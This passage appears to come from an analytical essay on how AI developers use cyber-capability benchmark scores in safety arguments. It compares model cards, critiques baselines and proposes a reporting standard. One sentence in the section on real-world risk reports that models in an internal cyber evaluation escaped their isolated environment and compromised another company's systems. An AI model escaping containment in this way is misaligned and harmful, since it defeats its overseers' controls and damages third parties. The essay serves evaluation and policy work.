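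Amazon tested whether Nova 2.0 Lite could attack alone and whether it could help a person. It ran the model on Hack The Box without help, with extra context when it failed, and with a human working alongside it. The test with a human matters because the model improved on Cybench when it received step-by-step guidance, which a human attacker could also provide. Amazon set its threshold at enabling a non-expert to find and exploit high-value vulnerabilities, but it concluded that the model gives no material help to "moderately skilled actors", who may have less to gain from basic advice than beginners do. A trial with beginners would match the threshold better.

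### Where a question score fits in a full argument

The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues shows what a complete argument for inability would contain. It breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into narrower claims until evidence can support each one:

1. The developer identifies the easiest ways in which the model could cause harm. Each consists of an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure.
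2. It chooses tasks that stand in for the method, with separate capture-the-flag challenges for finding and for exploiting vulnerabilities.
3. It decides how to test the model: automatically, automatically with human oversight, or in an experiment with people who use the model.
4. It shows that the model doesn't raise the attacker to the next level of skill, in this case that of a cybersecurity apprentice.

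Each time a developer replaces a broad claim with a narrower one, it relies on an assumption that also needs support. Failing the challenges is evidence of inability only if the challenges resemble real attacks and the test conditions are realistic. To check this, the developer can ask experts or give the same tasks to people of known skill.

A low score on a knowledge test would work best as evidence that a model is a poor adviser, since advisers answer questions. It would be weak evidence about whether the model can carry out an attack on its own. Even to judge the model as an adviser, readers need a human score for comparison. xAI's tables give a human baseline of 61% for WMDP's biology questions and 43% for chemistry, but none for security. Without one, readers can't tell whether a model that scores 62% on the security questions knows less than an apprentice.

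A high question score can be a reason to doubt a low score on hands-on challenges. If a model answers 85% of security questions but solves almost none of the challenges, the evaluator should check for refusals, filters or poor agent software before concluding that the model can't carry out attacks.

The template also treats familiar and new kinds of attack separately. Developers can test a model on familiar ones before release. For attacks that nobody has yet thought of, Goemans and colleagues ask for monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the argument and proof that the developer could respond in time, none of which a pre-release score can replace.

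### Claiming that existing models are just as capable

Meta makes a more modest claim about CWM: that it poses no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem. Meta gives this as its reason for releasing the weights. The reasoning is sensible, since another model probably gives attackers little if they can already download an equally capable one. Meta compared CWM with three open-weight models from 2025 and found it comparable or weaker in cyber capability.

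This claim needs evidence precise enough to detect a meaningful difference. CWM solved 10 of the 40 Cybench challenges and gpt-oss-120b solved 11. If the two results are independent, the 95% margin on the difference is about 19 percentage points, so CWM could be up to 17 points better. The real margin is probably somewhat smaller because both models attempted the same challenges. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 600 challenges of similar difficulty. There are enough security questions to compare two models to within about 3 points, but they measure knowledge. CyberGym has enough hands-on tasks to be a better basis for the claim.

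The developer also has to show that the models would remain equal in an attacker's hands. Meta assumed that the attacker isn't an expert in developing language models and left out malicious fine-tuning, which it plans to study in future. This is a large omission for open weights, because the benefit of further training varies so much, as the Qwen models' gains on CyberGym showed. Cost also matters, because more attackers may be able to afford a smaller model with the same score. CWM has 32 billion parameters, while the Qwen model in Meta's comparison has 480 billion, although it uses only 35 billion at a time.

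Comparisons between companies are even less certain because the tests differ. xAI judged that Grok 4.1, which scored 39% on Cybench, performed similarly to other frontier models, but Anthropic had reported 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months earlier. Different agent software might explain the gap, or Grok 4.1 might have been weaker, in which case xAI's comparison overstated its ability.

Which of two models scores lower can also depend on the test. xAI placed Grok 4 Fast below Grok 4 in dual-use capabilities, which is true of their Cybench scores but not of their security question scores. Grok 4 Fast's lead on the questions is only 2.4 points and might be chance. Under the EU Code's shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer", however, xAI would have to explain that lead, because each relevant benchmark is checked separately.

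#### A baseline that rises

Even a perfect comparison has a more basic weakness, because every release can raise the baseline for the next one. For example, CAISI found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models. A developer applying Meta's reasoning after that could release any open-weight model up to Kimi K3's level, including one that sometimes completes AISI's range The Last Ones. That model would add little to the risk, but the standard for what is acceptable would have moved because another company published its weights, whatever its reasons.

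The same reasoning is even weaker when the baseline is the strongest closed model. xAI concluded in April 2026 that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase cyber risk because its Cybench score of 53% did not exceed the frontier. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93% two months earlier, so a Grok model that scored 90% would have met the same condition, despite being far more capable than the one xAI released. Closed models also come with safeguards, so a new model with equal ability and weaker safeguards would give attackers something new.

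A comparison is more convincing if the developer has shown that the baseline models are below the capability threshold. Meta has some evidence of this. None of the four models it tested fully compromised a single Hack The Box machine, let alone the whole corporate network that Meta's first threshold requires. This result supports Meta's "moderate" risk rating for CWM better than the comparison does. For later models, Meta could keep the same absolute threshold and state the baseline's date and strength, so that readers can see how far the baseline has moved.

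### Claiming that further testing wasn't needed

A low score on a knowledge test best supports the claim that a model did not need a full hands-on test. That claim is about how the developer spent its testing budget, and a model can be dangerous even if it was reasonable to skip the hands-on test. None of the ten documents makes this claim, since the developers tested all ten models hands-on.

A developer can cite a model's low score as reassurance only if it fixed the cut-off before seeing the score and has an estimate of the screen's sensitivity, including the results of any random audits. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from other models.

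The Frontier Model Forum describes cyber thresholds as points at which a model may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. A developer should say which kind of threshold it means. A model below the threshold for further assessment has only passed a screen, but a reader could easily think that someone has tested it for dangerous abilities and found none.

Used this way, tests that take little work are proportionate for weak models. Building a cyber range to examine a 3-billion-parameter customer-service model would take staff away from models that are much more likely to be dangerous. Microsoft justifies its first tier in a similar way, and the weaker models still fall under its general AI governance programme. The argument does not apply to strong coding models or open-weight models.

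### From capability to real-world risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) criticises cyber evaluations in general, including hands-on ones. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies the hazard and provides part of the frequency estimate, by measuring how reliably a model can do the task. How often attackers will use the model also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little expertise and helps them evade defences. The consequences depend on who the attackers are, whether the attacks are new and how many more people can carry them out.

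Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and language models write fluent emails cheaply. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Writing the emails was apparently not what limited the attackers. Some scammers even make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A test of how convincingly a model writes would then measure the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

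Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 prompts of the kind an attacker might type into a chat assistant, such as whether it is possible to search a Linux system's process files for access keys. Leading models usually complied, but their answers were only moderately accurate. The researchers rated the overall risk as moderate because the help offered limited practical advantages. Open questions like these are closer than multiple-choice items to how an attacker would use an adviser. But their coverage is uneven, and none of them deal with gaining initial access to a network or moving between its machines.

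This criticism is mostly aimed at treating a high score as proof of high risk, but it also applies to low scores, which leave out the same factors. For example, a fairly weak model that makes a common scam ten times cheaper to run could do more damage than a stronger model that few criminals use.

The criticism is also somewhat weaker than it was in early 2025, because it depends on the assumption that a capability becomes dangerous only when attackers adopt it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face. The models caused this harm without a criminal choosing to use them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the American think tank CSIS, uses the incident to explain that evaluators need to ask what a model can do itself,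 as well as what it enables others to do.

Capability tests are therefore necessary, but a developer that makes a claim about risk should also explain who might use the model and how. According to the Frontier Model Forum, several companies already identify how different attackers could cause harm and design their evaluations around this analysis. Publishing the analysis with the scores would let outsiders judge whether the tests cover the likely dangers.

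### Is a partial report better than none?

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers normally publish (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). The card that gives the model's scores is dated 20 August, and the public had no such report to examine before then. The disclosure was incomplete, but it made comparisons possible. Most of the weaknesses described above are visible only because developers published figures they could have withheld.

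Developers might publish less if they were criticized for every imperfect number but not for withholding results. This is a good reason to welcome a question score published on its own, provided that the developer doesn't present it as proof of safety. But when disclosure is voluntary, developers can also choose what to leave out. xAI had reported a security question score for earlier models but left it out of the Grok 4.5 card. It published Grok 4.5's score of 83.2% only in the next model's card. That was lower than Grok 4.20's 91%, so the omission probably hid nothing alarming, but readers couldn't have known that when xAI released Grok 4.5.

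### What a document should state

A shared reporting standard would make such omissions easier to spot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations, prepared in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first edition covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and there appears to be no cyber edition yet. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. Each report included useful details that the others lacked, even though all three were among the most thorough of their time.

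Much of the same approach would work for security questions. A document that uses a question score as reassurance should state at least the following:

| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Test version | Name, number of questions and any changes | WMDP's security part exists in versions with 1,987 and 2,225 questions |
| Refusals | Which safeguards were on, how often the model refused and how refusals counted | Two cards describe the same Grok 4.5 scores differently |
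| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, reasoning settings and number of attempts | xAI ran Grok Code Fast 1's tests in agent software with access to search |
| Cut-off | The score, when the developer fixed it and what happens above it | Readers can't check a threshold without a figure |
| Calibration models | The models behind the cut-off, with their question scores and hands-on results | The cut-off is only as good as these results |
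| Error | The margin on the score and the plausible range for the screen's sensitivity | A precise score can come from a screen that misses many dangerous models |
| Limits | Which claim the score supports and which it doesn't | Readers may mistake an excused model for a fully tested one |

For the small customer-service model described earlier, all of this fits into a paragraph. The five calibration models here are invented:

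> The developer ran WMDP's 1,987 security questions on a version of the model without refusal training, using the best of several prompts and no tools. The model scored 34%, with a 95% margin of 2 points either way, which is below the 50% cut-off fixed in advance. That cut-off has flagged all five models that hands-on tests found to be above the capability threshold, but five models are too few to rule out a true sensitivity as low as 55%. The developer did not filter security text out of the training data. The model also solved none of 43 easy hands-on tasks. The developer therefore skipped the full hands-on test, but has not shown that the model is below the capability threshold. It will screen the model again after any retraining, and before letting it run commands.
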